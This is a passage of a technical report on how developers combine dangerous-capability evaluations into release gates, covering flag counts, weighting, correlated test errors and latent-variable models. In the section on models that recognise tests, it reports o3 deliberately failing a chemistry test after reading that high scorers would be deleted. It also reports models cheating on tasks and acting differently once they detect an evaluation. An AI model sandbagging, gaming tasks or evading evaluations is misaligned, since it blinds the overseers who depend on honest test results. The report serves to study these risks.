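Confusing the two can produce a bad gate. Suppose the three weak tests in the example concern the last and most frightening stage of an attack, so a developer gives each of them a weight of 2 and each accurate test a weight of 1. A model that both accurate tests flag is 57% likely to be dangerous, and to hold it the developer must set k at 2 or lower. A single flag from a weak test then also holds a model, although that model is only 0.4% likely to be dangerous.

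More severe harm should raise the loss assigned to a miss, which lowers the cutoff for the whole gate. Value weights are more suitable for defining the capability threshold. If a safety policy defines a model as dangerous when it has enough of several abilities, someone has to decide how much each ability contributes. The developer can then use evidence weights to judge from the tests whether the model has those abilities.

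When weights are set by dimension, a developer may halve the weight of each of two similar virology tasks, either because it thinks virology should not dominate the verdict or as a rough correction for errors the tasks share. The size of the correction should depend on how much those errors overlap, which the developer can investigate, but no experiment can settle how important virology ought to be.

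### When a sum measures ability

Item response models lead to a similar result for ability on a continuous scale. Under the Rasch model, in which all tests have the same discrimination a, the probability of a pattern of results at ability θ is proportional to

e^(aθ × number of flags)

apart from factors that depend only on the pattern or only on θ. The number of flags therefore contains all the information that the results provide about θ. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Under the two-parameter model, the sufficient summary is a weighted sum with the tests' discriminations as weights. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the two-parameter model because the items in its safety benchmarks vary substantially in discrimination.

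Difficulty does not affect the weights in either case, so a flag gets no extra weight for coming from a harder test. If two AI models each have three flags, the one that succeeded on harder tests must have failed easier ones, and under the Rasch model these effects cancel exactly.

This also means a plain count can be the best rule even when tests have different error rates, as long as their weights are equal. A test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a weight of 3.58. So does a harder test with rates of 50% and 2.7%, and an easier one with about 94% and 30%.

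Even when the weights differ, the count still ranks groups of models correctly if three conditions hold: the tests measure a single hidden ability, their errors are independent at each level of ability, and no test becomes less likely to raise a flag as ability rises. Under these conditions, the probability that ability exceeds any given level never falls as the count of flags rises. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) draws attention to this largely ignored theorem, which Grayson published in 1988.

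In the example with two accurate and three weak tests, the average probability of danger is 6.6% for models with two flags and 38% for models with three, so a developer who knew only the counts would be right to worry more about the second group. But the theorem does not apply to individual patterns of flags. A model flagged by both accurate tests is far more likely to be dangerous than one flagged by all three weak tests, despite having fewer flags.

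### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether to add up the answers to a questionnaire or estimate a score from a latent-variable model. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argue that adding up the answers amounts to using a latent-variable model that assumes every item reflects the hidden trait equally strongly and with equal error. Researchers who use sums should therefore have to justify those assumptions.

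Their most striking example uses data on 301 schoolchildren who took six tests of mental ability. Two students had the same total of 28, but one did well on the three verbal tests and the other scored mainly on tests of speed. A model with a single hidden ability gave the verbal tests much more weight, and placed the first student 1.43 standard deviations above the average and the second 0.88 below it. If a school admitted students above a cutoff, which of them got in could depend on the scoring method.

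But the model with one ability fitted the data poorly. Widaman and Revelle (2024), in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, conclude that neither score in this example had a valid interpretation. McNeish and Wolf went on to show that the tests measured two abilities, verbal and speed. The three tests of each ability had similar weights, and their sums closely matched the estimated scores, with an R² of 0.99 for verbal ability and 0.96 for speed. The example is therefore better evidence against adding up tests of different abilities than against equal weights.

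McNeish and Wolf have a stronger argument about cutoffs. Even though the two methods' scores had an R² of 0.96, students with the same sum had estimated scores that ranged over about half a standard deviation. Two scoring methods can therefore correlate highly and still give many different verdicts near the cutoff, which could be serious in a high-stakes decision.

Widaman and Revelle's best argument for equal weights is that researchers who add the same items in the same way can compare their results, whereas estimated weights differ from sample to sample. They also found that sums generalized better than estimated scores to new samples of moderate size. They accept that estimated scores may be preferable for high-stakes decisions, such as those based on the SAT, if the scoring is based on very large samples. A release decision has high stakes, but developers do not have thousands of AI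 models from which to estimate weights.

To test how much is lost by using sums, Sijtsma and colleagues simulated test-takers with known abilities and compared the sum with an ability score estimated by a two-parameter model. With 500 people, ten items and a correctly specified model, the sum correlated with true ability at 0.792 and the estimate at 0.788. When the items varied more in discrimination, the estimate did slightly better, at 0.792 against 0.783. When the assumed curves had the wrong shape, the sum could do much better, with 0.898 against 0.824 in one case. The sum did better in 78% of the settings they reported, but they say they were looking for such cases and do not consider the percentage representative.

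These correlations describe the whole range of ability, but a release decision depends on accuracy near one cutoff. Still, the simulation shows that estimation error can cancel the theoretical advantage of better weights, even with hundreds of test-takers.

In a later rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom add an argument about fairness. Students can understand equal weights before an exam, but weights from a statistical procedure may be unknown until afterwards. If the examiner publishes the statistical weights in advance, students may prepare differently, which can make the weights wrong. A developer might likewise concentrate on lowering its model's score on the test with the largest weight, which would make that test less informative.

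The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. McNeish (2025), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, reports no major disagreement with the content of Sijtsma and colleagues' defence of sum scores, but he worries that researchers will take it as permission to skip the checks. Sijtsma and colleagues agree that, in many cases, researchers should show that an item response model fits the data before using the sum. A developer that cites their work to justify counting flags therefore still has reason to fit a latent-variable model, if only to check that the tests measure one ability.

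### Where the verdicts separate

The equivalence fails when errors are correlated within a group, because the probability of danger can then depend on which tests' errors overlap. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* shows that the best rule uses correlations among pairs, triples and all larger sets of sensors. For five tests, that is up to 26 correlations per group. The equivalence also fails for harms with alternative pathways. If capabilities A and B together are dangerous but A and C together are not, harmless models that have A tend to lack B, so the tests for A and B are not independent among harmless models.

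The two methods can also disagree when tests are missing. A plain count scores a test that nobody ran as zero, the same as a clean result, but only the clean result is evidence of safety. In the running example, a model with two flags and three clean results has a 7% chance of being dangerous. If two of the three clean tests had not been run, the chance would be 61%. Under a counting rule with k fixed at 3, the developer would release the model in both cases.

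*A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that a weighted vote remains optimal when some people give no answer, as long as missing answers add nothing to the log-odds. The proof assumes that answers are equally likely to be missing whichever label is correct. A developer that skips a test because it expects a bad result violates this assumption. If tests are missing for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, the developer can still use a count by recalculating k for the tests that remain. When three tests remain and wrongly releasing a model is as bad as wrongly withholding it, k is 2.

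Converting graded scores to flags discards information. Suppose the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves with the same spread, and the cutoff flags the usual 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Knowing only that a model was flagged multiplies the odds of danger by 8. Knowing the score itself multiplies them by only 1.6 if it is exactly at the cutoff, and by 61 if it is three standard deviations above the harmless average. A score just below the cutoff is also slight evidence of danger, but the counting rule treats it as a clean result, which would multiply the odds by 2/9. Under these assumptions, the 0.01 by which Mythos 5.1 exceeded the cutoff on one virology task would hardly change the odds if the developer used the score itself.

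The weighted rule extends easily to graded results. In Dietrich's version, each person's input can be a vote, an abstention, a probability or a choice from a list of statements such as "I am rather sure of guilt". Each possible input adds its own log-likelihood ratio to the total. A developer could therefore use all five levels of an expert rating without assuming the levels are equally spaced, but it would need to know how often dangerous and harmless models receive each rating.

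Finally, a latent-variable model gives a probability, while a count gives only a verdict. With k = 3, a developer would release both a model with no flags and a model with two, although their chances of being dangerous are 0.006% and 7%. If it knew these probabilities, it could release the first model widely and either restrict the second or test it further.

That probability is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013), no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies when the accuracies have to be estimated. Putting estimates directly into the formula can also produce serious errors. If a test has raised no false alarms on ten harmless models, its estimated false-alarm rate f is zero and its weight is infinite, so a single flag from it would hold any model.

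A Bayesian analyst who started by treating every value of f as equally likely would use an average of 1/12 after those ten results, but could not rule out a value as high as 0.24. If all five tests in the running example had a false-alarm rate of 0.24, three flags would mean a 22% chance of danger instead of 74%. The analyst can report this uncertainty with the probability, but the flag count doesn't reflect it because it is three at either false-alarm rate.

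## What does correlation between evaluations do to a k-of-n gate?

The values of k calculated so far assume that the tests err independently. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, a gate with the same k misses more dangerous models, and extra tests help less. Whether the gate should then be stricter or more lenient depends on the form of the correlation.

### A model of tests that err together

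Pollanen considers a team that has hundreds of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run and uses a fixed set of tests to decide which to release. Each checkpoint is either acceptable or unacceptable, which in a dangerous-capability gate means harmless or dangerous.

Pollanen's gates release a checkpoint if it passes at least r of n tests. Each failed test is a flag, so this is the same as holding a checkpoint with k or more flags, where k = n − r + 1. Requiring 12 passes out of 12 is therefore the union rule (k = 1), and requiring 11 out of 12 is k = 2.

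Every checkpoint has a hidden score on each test:

score on test j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × εⱼ

θ and the ε's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A checkpoint has one θ for all its tests and a separate ε for each test. It passes a test if its score is above a cutoff, so a high score means it looks safe. For a dangerous checkpoint, θ measures how hard the danger is to detect with the whole set of tests. For a harmless one, it measures how clearly the tests as a whole show that it is harmless. Within each class, dangerous or harmless, the correlation between a checkpoint's scores on any two tests is ρ.

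The cutoff c is set separately for each class to produce the right error rates. In Pollanen's main example, a dangerous checkpoint passes each test with probability 0.3, which makes c about 0.52, and a harmless one fails each test with probability 0.05, which makes c about −1.64. For a given θ,

P(pass) = Φ((√ρ × θ − c) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Once θ is fixed, the tests are independent, so the binomial formula gives the chance of at least r passes. Averaging that chance over all values of θ gives the probability of release:

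P(release) = ∫ P(at least r passes out of n, given θ) φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is the normal density, which gives more weight to the more common values of θ.

Suppose ρ is 0.3. A dangerous checkpoint with an average θ passes each test about 27% of the time and almost never passes all eight. One whose θ is two standard deviations above average passes each test 75% of the time and has a 10% chance of passing all eight. Few checkpoints are that well hidden, but they raise the overall chance that a dangerous checkpoint passes all eight tests to about 0.9%, compared with 0.007% if the tests were independent.

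Pollanen judges a gate by two numbers. One is the share of harmless checkpoints it releases, h. The other is precision, the share of released checkpoints that are harmless. If the gate releases a share q of the dangerous checkpoints, and there are Ω dangerous checkpoints for every harmless one,

precision = 1 / (1 + Ω × q/h)

In the main example, Ω is 100, so a precision of 99% requires a q/h of at most 0.000101. Under the union rule with eight independent tests, q is 0.3⁸ = 0.0000656 and h is 0.95⁸ = 0.663, so q/h is 0.000099 and the gate just meets the target. With seven tests, q/h is 0.00031 and the gate misses the target.

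### How many tests a 99% target takes

Correlation makes this target much harder to reach. The table gives Pollanen's results for the union rule with the same error rates and the same ratio of 100 dangerous checkpoints to each harmless one.

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 90% precision | Harmless checkpoints kept | Tests needed for 99% precision | Harmless checkpoints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
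| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers grow so fast because the first few tests catch the easy-to-catch dangerous checkpoints. Those that remain have a high θ, so each further test catches a smaller share of them. Every test also adds another chance of a false alarm. At a correlation of 0.5, the team would need 5,182 tests and would reject more than nine in ten harmless checkpoints.

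If the tests are independent, a team can avoid this waste by adding tests and raising k. Pollanen also calculates the most lenient gate that reaches 99% precision for a given number of tests. The table gives each gate's k, with the share of harmless checkpoints it keeps in brackets.

| Correlation ρ | 10 tests | 20 tests | 40 tests | 80 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (60%) | 6 (100%) | 17 (100%) | 40 (100%) |
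| 0.1 | None | 2 (74%) | 7 (97%) | 17 (99%) |
| 0.3 | None | None | None | 1 (28%) |
| 0.5 | None | None | None | None |

With 80 independent tests, the team can allow up to 39 flags per checkpoint and still release almost no dangerous checkpoints, but if the correlation between tests is 0.3, it can't allow even one flag without releasing too many.

Even an unlimited number of tests would not eliminate the gate's errors if the tests were correlated. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the team holds any checkpoint that at least 30% of the tests flag. With independent tests, both kinds of error would disappear as the team added more tests, because the share of tests flagging a checkpoint would approach 70% for dangerous checkpoints and 5% for harmless ones. With correlated tests, the team would still release about 3.9% of dangerous checkpoints and hold about 1.4% of harmless ones, because adding tests averages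 out the ε's but not the θ that all the tests share.

Correlation's one benefit under the union rule is that the gate releases more harmless checkpoints. With 20 tests, it releases 36% of them if the tests are independent and 56% if ρ is 0.3, because the false alarms are concentrated on fewer checkpoints. But precision drops to 86%, since the gate also releases far more dangerous checkpoints. Pollanen therefore warns against replacing a correlated set of tests with an "effective number" of independent ones, because one such number generally can't reproduce the release rates of both harmless and dangerous checkpoints.

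### Why stricter gates win in this model

If ρ is the same in both classes, lowering k always raises precision. Pollanen proves this by showing that each additional test a checkpoint passes makes it more likely to be harmless, however many it has already passed. Each additional flag therefore makes danger more likely, as it does with independent tests. Because the tests are also interchangeable, counting the flags is still the best way to combine them, and correlation changes only the best value of k.

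Pollanen recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target, because a team that cared only about precision would always choose the union rule, however many harmless checkpoints it blocked. If no gate meets the target, the team should say so openly, since the strictest gate can look like a safe default even when it falls well short.

In a worked example, a team has 500 checkpoints, ten of them harmless, and 12 tests with the usual error rates. The team assumes that the correlation ρ is 0.2, but the true value is 0.4.

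| k | Dangerous released, if ρ = 0.2 | Precision | Dangerous released, if ρ = 0.4 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 94% | 4.3 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 79% | 12.8 | 40% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 57% | 25.7 | 27% |

Under the union rule, the team expects to release 0.4 dangerous checkpoints but releases 4.3 on average. This mistake lowers precision by more than moving from k = 1 to k = 2 would have. The team had never measured ρ, as is common. A developer could spend months refining the error rate of each test and still not know how often the tests fail together.

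### One candidate instead of a pool

The most alarming of these numbers depend on assuming 100 dangerous checkpoints for every harmless one. That ratio may suit a team sifting through a large training run. But a frontier developer usually has one finished model to judge, and in the running example nine out of ten candidates are harmless.

Changing only this assumption makes the problem much smaller. With nine harmless models for every dangerous one and Pollanen's error rates, the union rule reaches 99% precision with three independent tests. It still needs only three if ρ is 0.3, and four if ρ is 0.5, compared with 5,182 before. But 99% is an easy target when 90% of candidates are harmless before any testing. Reaching 99.9% takes five independent tests, or ten if ρ is 0.3.

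Pollanen defines precision for a checkpoint drawn from the pool before testing, so it does not apply to a winner the team later picks from those that passed. Precision also means something different for a developer with only one model. Ω then becomes the pre-test odds that the model is dangerous, which the developer has to estimate from earlier models and expert judgement. The developer can also hold the model without discarding it.

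Pollanen acknowledges two other simplifying assumptions, that all the tests have the same error rates and that every pair has the same correlation. Separate error rates are easy to add to the calculation, but a real set of evaluations might need several shared factors, which make the integral harder to compute.

### Measuring correlation in the right group

The ρ in this model is a within-class correlation, so a correlation measured across a mixed group of models can't replace it. In the running example, with independent errors, the correlation between any two tests across all candidates is 0.0441 / (0.17 × 0.83) = 0.31. A developer that used 0.31 as ρ in Pollanen's formula would correct for shared errors that don't exist.

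Yes-or-no results are less correlated than the hidden scores behind them, which ρ describes. If each test passes half of a class, a ρ of 0.5 produces a correlation of only 0.33 between the recorded passes. A developer that used the correlation between flags as ρ would therefore understate ρ, even if it had measured that correlation correctly within the right class.

Pollanen points out that public leaderboards do not identify any of the model's inputs without further assumptions, because they don't label which AI systems are dangerous. If a developer has a measure of danger that it didn't use in the gate, it can split its past systems by that measure to estimate the inputs, but the estimates will only be as good as the measure.

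Pollanen's most instructive example has two tests. Suppose half of the dangerous models are flagged by both tests and half by neither, while every harmless model is flagged by exactly one test, which is equally likely to be either. Each test flags half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but the two tests together classify every model correctly because a model is dangerous exactly when the results agree. If the two classes are equally common, the tests are uncorrelated in the pooled results.

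No count rule works here. With k = 1, the developer holds back every harmless model and releases half of the dangerous ones. With k = 2, it releases all the harmless models but still releases half of the dangerous ones. Real tests will not behave so neatly, but the example shows that dependence between tests can itself be evidence when it differs between the two classes.

### A cause that silences every test

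In Pollanen's model, the shared factor shifts every AI model's results to some degree. A common cause can also affect only a few models but make every test miss them. Suppose something prevents all five tests in the running example from flagging 15% of dangerous models. To keep its overall sensitivity at 80%, each test must then detect 94% of the remaining dangerous models (0.8 / 0.85). Errors are otherwise independent, and each test still has a 10% false-alarm rate on harmless models.

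A developer that checked each test separately would not notice the change, because each test's error rates stay the same. The correlation between two tests among dangerous models rises from 0 to 0.71, but in the pooled results it rises only from 0.31 to 0.39. The table shows the effect on 1,000 candidates, 100 of them dangerous.

| k | Harmless models held | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, common cause |
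|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 0.03 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 73 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 26 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 67 | 37 |

With correlated evaluations, the union rule's miss rate rises from 0.03% to 15%. The dangerous models it misses have no flags, so changing k can't catch them without holding every model.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false hold, the common cause raises the best k from 2 to 3. Choosing 2 instead of 3 adds 66 false holds whether or not errors are independent, but it prevents about five misses with independent errors and only 0.15 with the common cause. Lowering k catches few more models with the common cause because the dangerous models that are still detectable mostly have four or five flags, and the other dangerous models have none.

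The probabilities of danger change even more.

| Flags | Probability of danger, independent errors | Probability of danger, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 74% | 25% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

Five clean results would reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 1,850 if the tests were independent, but here they reduce them by a factor of about 4. If the same cause also made all five tests come back clean for 15% of harmless models, the factor would still be about 4.

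A model with no flags is now more likely to be dangerous than a model with one. A single flag rules out the common cause, and a dangerous model unaffected by that cause would almost certainly have more than one flag. In this example, the common cause only has to affect about 1% of dangerous models for no flags to be a worse sign than one.

Whether counting still gives the best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false hold. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best possible rule is still to hold at three or more flags, because a 2.7% chance of danger is not quite enough to justify a hold. If a miss is more than about 35 times as bad, that chance is enough, and the best rule is to hold a model with no flags or at least three and release one with one or two. No weighted count can produce that rule, since adding a flag would have to turn a hold into a release.

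Holding every model with five clean results would stop 59% of harmless models, so a developer would do better to check whether the tests worked. Five more tests of the same kind would not help. If all ten came back clean, the probability of danger would rise from 2.7% to 4.6%, because a harmless model would usually have had at least one false alarm in ten tests. One more test would be much more useful if it had the usual error rates but the common cause couldn't affect it. A clean result on that test would lower the probability from 2.7% to 0.6%, and under the union rule the miss rate would fall from 15% to 3%.

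### The same correlation, the opposite advice

Pollanen's model can match the pairwise figures in this example and still lead to a different choice of k. With ρ at about 0.91 and the same error rates for each test, 15.3% of dangerous models get past both tests in any pair, as they do under the common cause. If ρ is equally high among harmless models, the best k at 20 to 1 falls from 2 to 1.

The difference comes from how strongly a single flag indicates danger. In Pollanen's model, a well-hidden dangerous model often triggers just one flag. About 4.2% of dangerous models and 4.8% of harmless ones have exactly one flag, so one flag implies a 9% chance of danger, which is enough to justify a hold. With the common cause, exactly one flag occurs in 33% of harmless models but only 0.005% of dangerous ones.

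A developer that measured both error rates and the correlation between every pair of misses could still choose the wrong k. It would also need to know whether shared errors weaken the tests gradually or disable them completely, and whether they also occur among harmless models. Pollanen notes that when correlations differ between dangerous and harmless models, a stricter gate need not have higher precision, and advises checking every value of k.

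### Lessons from safety engineering

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in k-of-n safety systems. An industrial plant may have three sensors and shut down if any two detect a dangerous condition. Requiring only one would cause more needless shutdowns, and requiring all three would allow one broken sensor to prevent a necessary shutdown. The two-of-three rule protects well against independent faults, but not against a common-cause failure, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on all three sensors.

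The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fixed share β of each sensor's failures affects every sensor at once. In the running example, each test misses 20% of dangerous models, and the common cause accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, so β is 75%. Engineers often assume a β of 10% or less for well-separated equipment. Even a β of 10% would raise the union rule's miss rate in the example to 2%, about 60 times the rate with independent errors.

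Engineers reduce β mainly by using different kinds of sensors. One might measure temperature and another pressure, with separate power supplies and maintenance crews. A release gate could likewise use different question writers, prompts, graders and types of evidence. A multiple-choice test may share fewer weaknesses with a human uplift trial than with a second multiple-choice test.

### Elicitation and shared question sources

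Weak elicitation is the most familiar common cause of correlation between AI evaluations. Anthropic calls getting the maximum scientific help out of a model a "challenging and error-prone process", even for expert researchers with a lot of experience using language models. Refusals lowered several kinds of results for Claude Mythos 5.1, and even the version without harmlessness safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

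Red-teamers and participants in uplift trials generally used this same early version, so a weakness specific to it could lower all their ratings together. Anthropic ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version, so those tests are a useful check on the human results, although they measure different abilities.

Outsiders often can't tell how much elicitation the tests in a gate have in common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. All three reports did poorly on some items, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions, even though they were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

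Tests can also share errors because the same people developed them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop all four of Anthropic's automated tests for known biological weapons, and Dyno Therapeutics supplied both kinds of automated test for novel weapons. If SecureBio's specialists overlooked an important route to a weapon, several tests could omit it. However, common authorship does not prove that the tests share errors, and other organisations contributed to some of them.

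The same source can link the gates of competing companies. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's model a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses. SecureBio obtained this score without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. If the model would have done better with Codex, every result obtained without it would be too low for the same reason.

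### Models that recognise tests

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This could be a common cause much like the one in the running example. Sandbagging would prevent positive results only in models that have the dangerous ability, since other models have no such ability to conceal. It could also affect tests from unrelated sources if the model recognised them all.

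There is good evidence that models can deliberately fail evaluations under some conditions. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, although the note gave it an obvious reason to fail.

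There is much less evidence of sandbagging without such a prompt. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they had tried to do so unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also found no sandbagging. These findings are reassuring, but less so than they would be for an ordinary fault, because successful sandbagging would be hard to detect.

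Models often recognise that they are being tested, and this appears to be increasing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines figures from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic's report contains little about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The audit also tested behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, so the 43% figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous models whose capabilities a common cause would hide from the evaluations.

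Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour sharply. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%), so a developer that had studied only Fable 5.1 would have had little reason to expect such a large effect.

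But recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. This suggests that recognition could produce shared misses or shared false alarms in a gate, depending on what the model believes the tests are for.

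*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models can recognise a test by recalling well-known benchmarks from their training data. A gate made up of famous public benchmarks would therefore give a model several chances to recognise a test in this way. A model would be less likely to recognise unpublished tasks that resemble ordinary work, though a capable one may still notice that a task is artificial.

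### Correlation that changes with the next model

A developer could try to measure all these effects on past models and adjust k accordingly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this might fail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They discuss the related problem of combining many pieces of research into one estimate of whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. If ten papers support the same reassuring conclusion but share a mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

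Bowkis and colleagues add that three or more results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two tests each independently flag a random half of all dangerous models, and a third flags a model exactly when one of the first two does but not both. Every pair of tests is uncorrelated, so a developer that checked only pairs would miss that any two results determine the third.

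Relying on fewer pieces of evidence would make the dependence between them easier to understand. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the verdict would then depend heavily on whoever chooses which evidence to keep. A gate with two very different tests may be easier to analyse than one with 20 similar tests, but it may miss a route to harm that neither test covers.

The correlation between tests can change suddenly when a new system gains an ability that earlier ones lacked. Suppose a developer estimates the error rates in the running example from models that never recognised a test. The developer finds no correlation within either class, so it chooses k = 2 and expects to miss 0.7 dangerous models in every 1,000 candidates. If 15% of dangerous models in the next generation can recognise and fail all five tests, and each test's overall sensitivity stays at 80%, the same gate will miss 15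 in every 1,000 candidates.

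## Can a latent-variable model be fitted and trusted with the data that exist?

The examples so far have assumed values for the error rates and correlations. To compute an actual probability of danger, a developer has to estimate these values from the results of past AI models. Researchers have fitted latent-variable models to large tables of AI test results, but most of those results don't come from dangerous-capability evaluations, and the tables don't record which AI models were dangerous.

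### The largest fit to safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to the prompts in eight safety benchmarks and kept the 5,067 usable prompts. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, estimating a difficulty and a discrimination for each prompt and an ability for each language model. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal.

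They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. Among the 134 language models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding factors always explains more variance, so these percentages alone don't show how many factors there are. The poor fit of the one-factor model is better evidence that there is more than one. It scored 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit, where a close fit would be below 0.06. Some criteria favoured three factors and others two, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

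The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Language models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Scores on the benchmark that penalises such over-refusal therefore correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on two of the benchmarks that reward refusal. Adding scores from both kinds of benchmark partly cancels the effect of refusal strictness, which both kinds measure.

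The study also tested whether all prompts in a benchmark discriminate equally well, as an unweighted count of safe answers assumes. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted values varied about tenfold within each one. But equal discrimination scored better on seven of the eight under BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since each benchmark adds hundreds of parameters and there are only about 170 language models to estimate them from. The prompts probably do differ in how well they discriminate, but 170 language models are too few to estimate every difference well.

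A split-half check showed how unreliable the estimates can be. The researchers randomly divided the language models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half kept, on average, only 28% of that discrimination in the second half on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. In a small group of models, some prompts happen to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly, and the fit then pushes those prompts' discrimination towards infinity. The earlier test with no false alarms in ten harmless models got an infinite weight in the same way.

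The remedy is regularisation, which here means adding priors that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones. With it, the top prompts kept 68% and 76% of their apparent discrimination. A developer should still expect the apparent discrimination of its best-looking tests to be partly due to luck, especially if it has results for far fewer AI models.

### Refusal is not capability

These eight benchmarks measure whether a language model refuses requests and is truthful, not whether it has a dangerous capability. A language model could refuse every harmful request and still be able to help design a weapon once someone removes its safeguards. The study shows that researchers can fit latent-variable models to data from AI systems on a large scale, but its three factors don't show how dangerous capability is structured.

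Capability benchmarks look much more one-dimensional. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, covering twelve benchmarks of knowledge, science, coding and professional work. Among the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supported keeping only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so it adds less confirmation than a study with separate data would.

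Some abilities may still be only weakly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlation between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04, although the study accepted correlations based on as few as five models. The number of factors also depends on how finely the analyst divides a benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per model for the whole of HarmBench, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) treats that benchmark's standard, contextual and copyright prompts as three separate factors.

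*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, is the closest example in biology. It fits a two-parameter model to 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, using only 29 AI models. Discrimination varied more on this benchmark than on any of the other five studied, so good weights would matter most here, but this benchmark also had the least data for estimating them. All the questions test knowledge, whereas a release decision also requires knowing how errors in knowledge tests correlate with errors in agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials. There appears to be no public dataset with results from all four for enough AI models to fit a latent-variable model.

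Building a latent-variable model would be difficult even if developers shared their results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only for the 107 text-only questions in a version released in July 2026, and warns against reading it as a score on the full test with images. SecureBio's score for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a run without the software OpenAI provides for agents. Results like these can't simply be treated as the same measurement. The Beam report also notes that the test does not directly measure successful laboratory work or how much the model improves a user's performance, and those are closer to what capability thresholds are about.

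### What the factor measures

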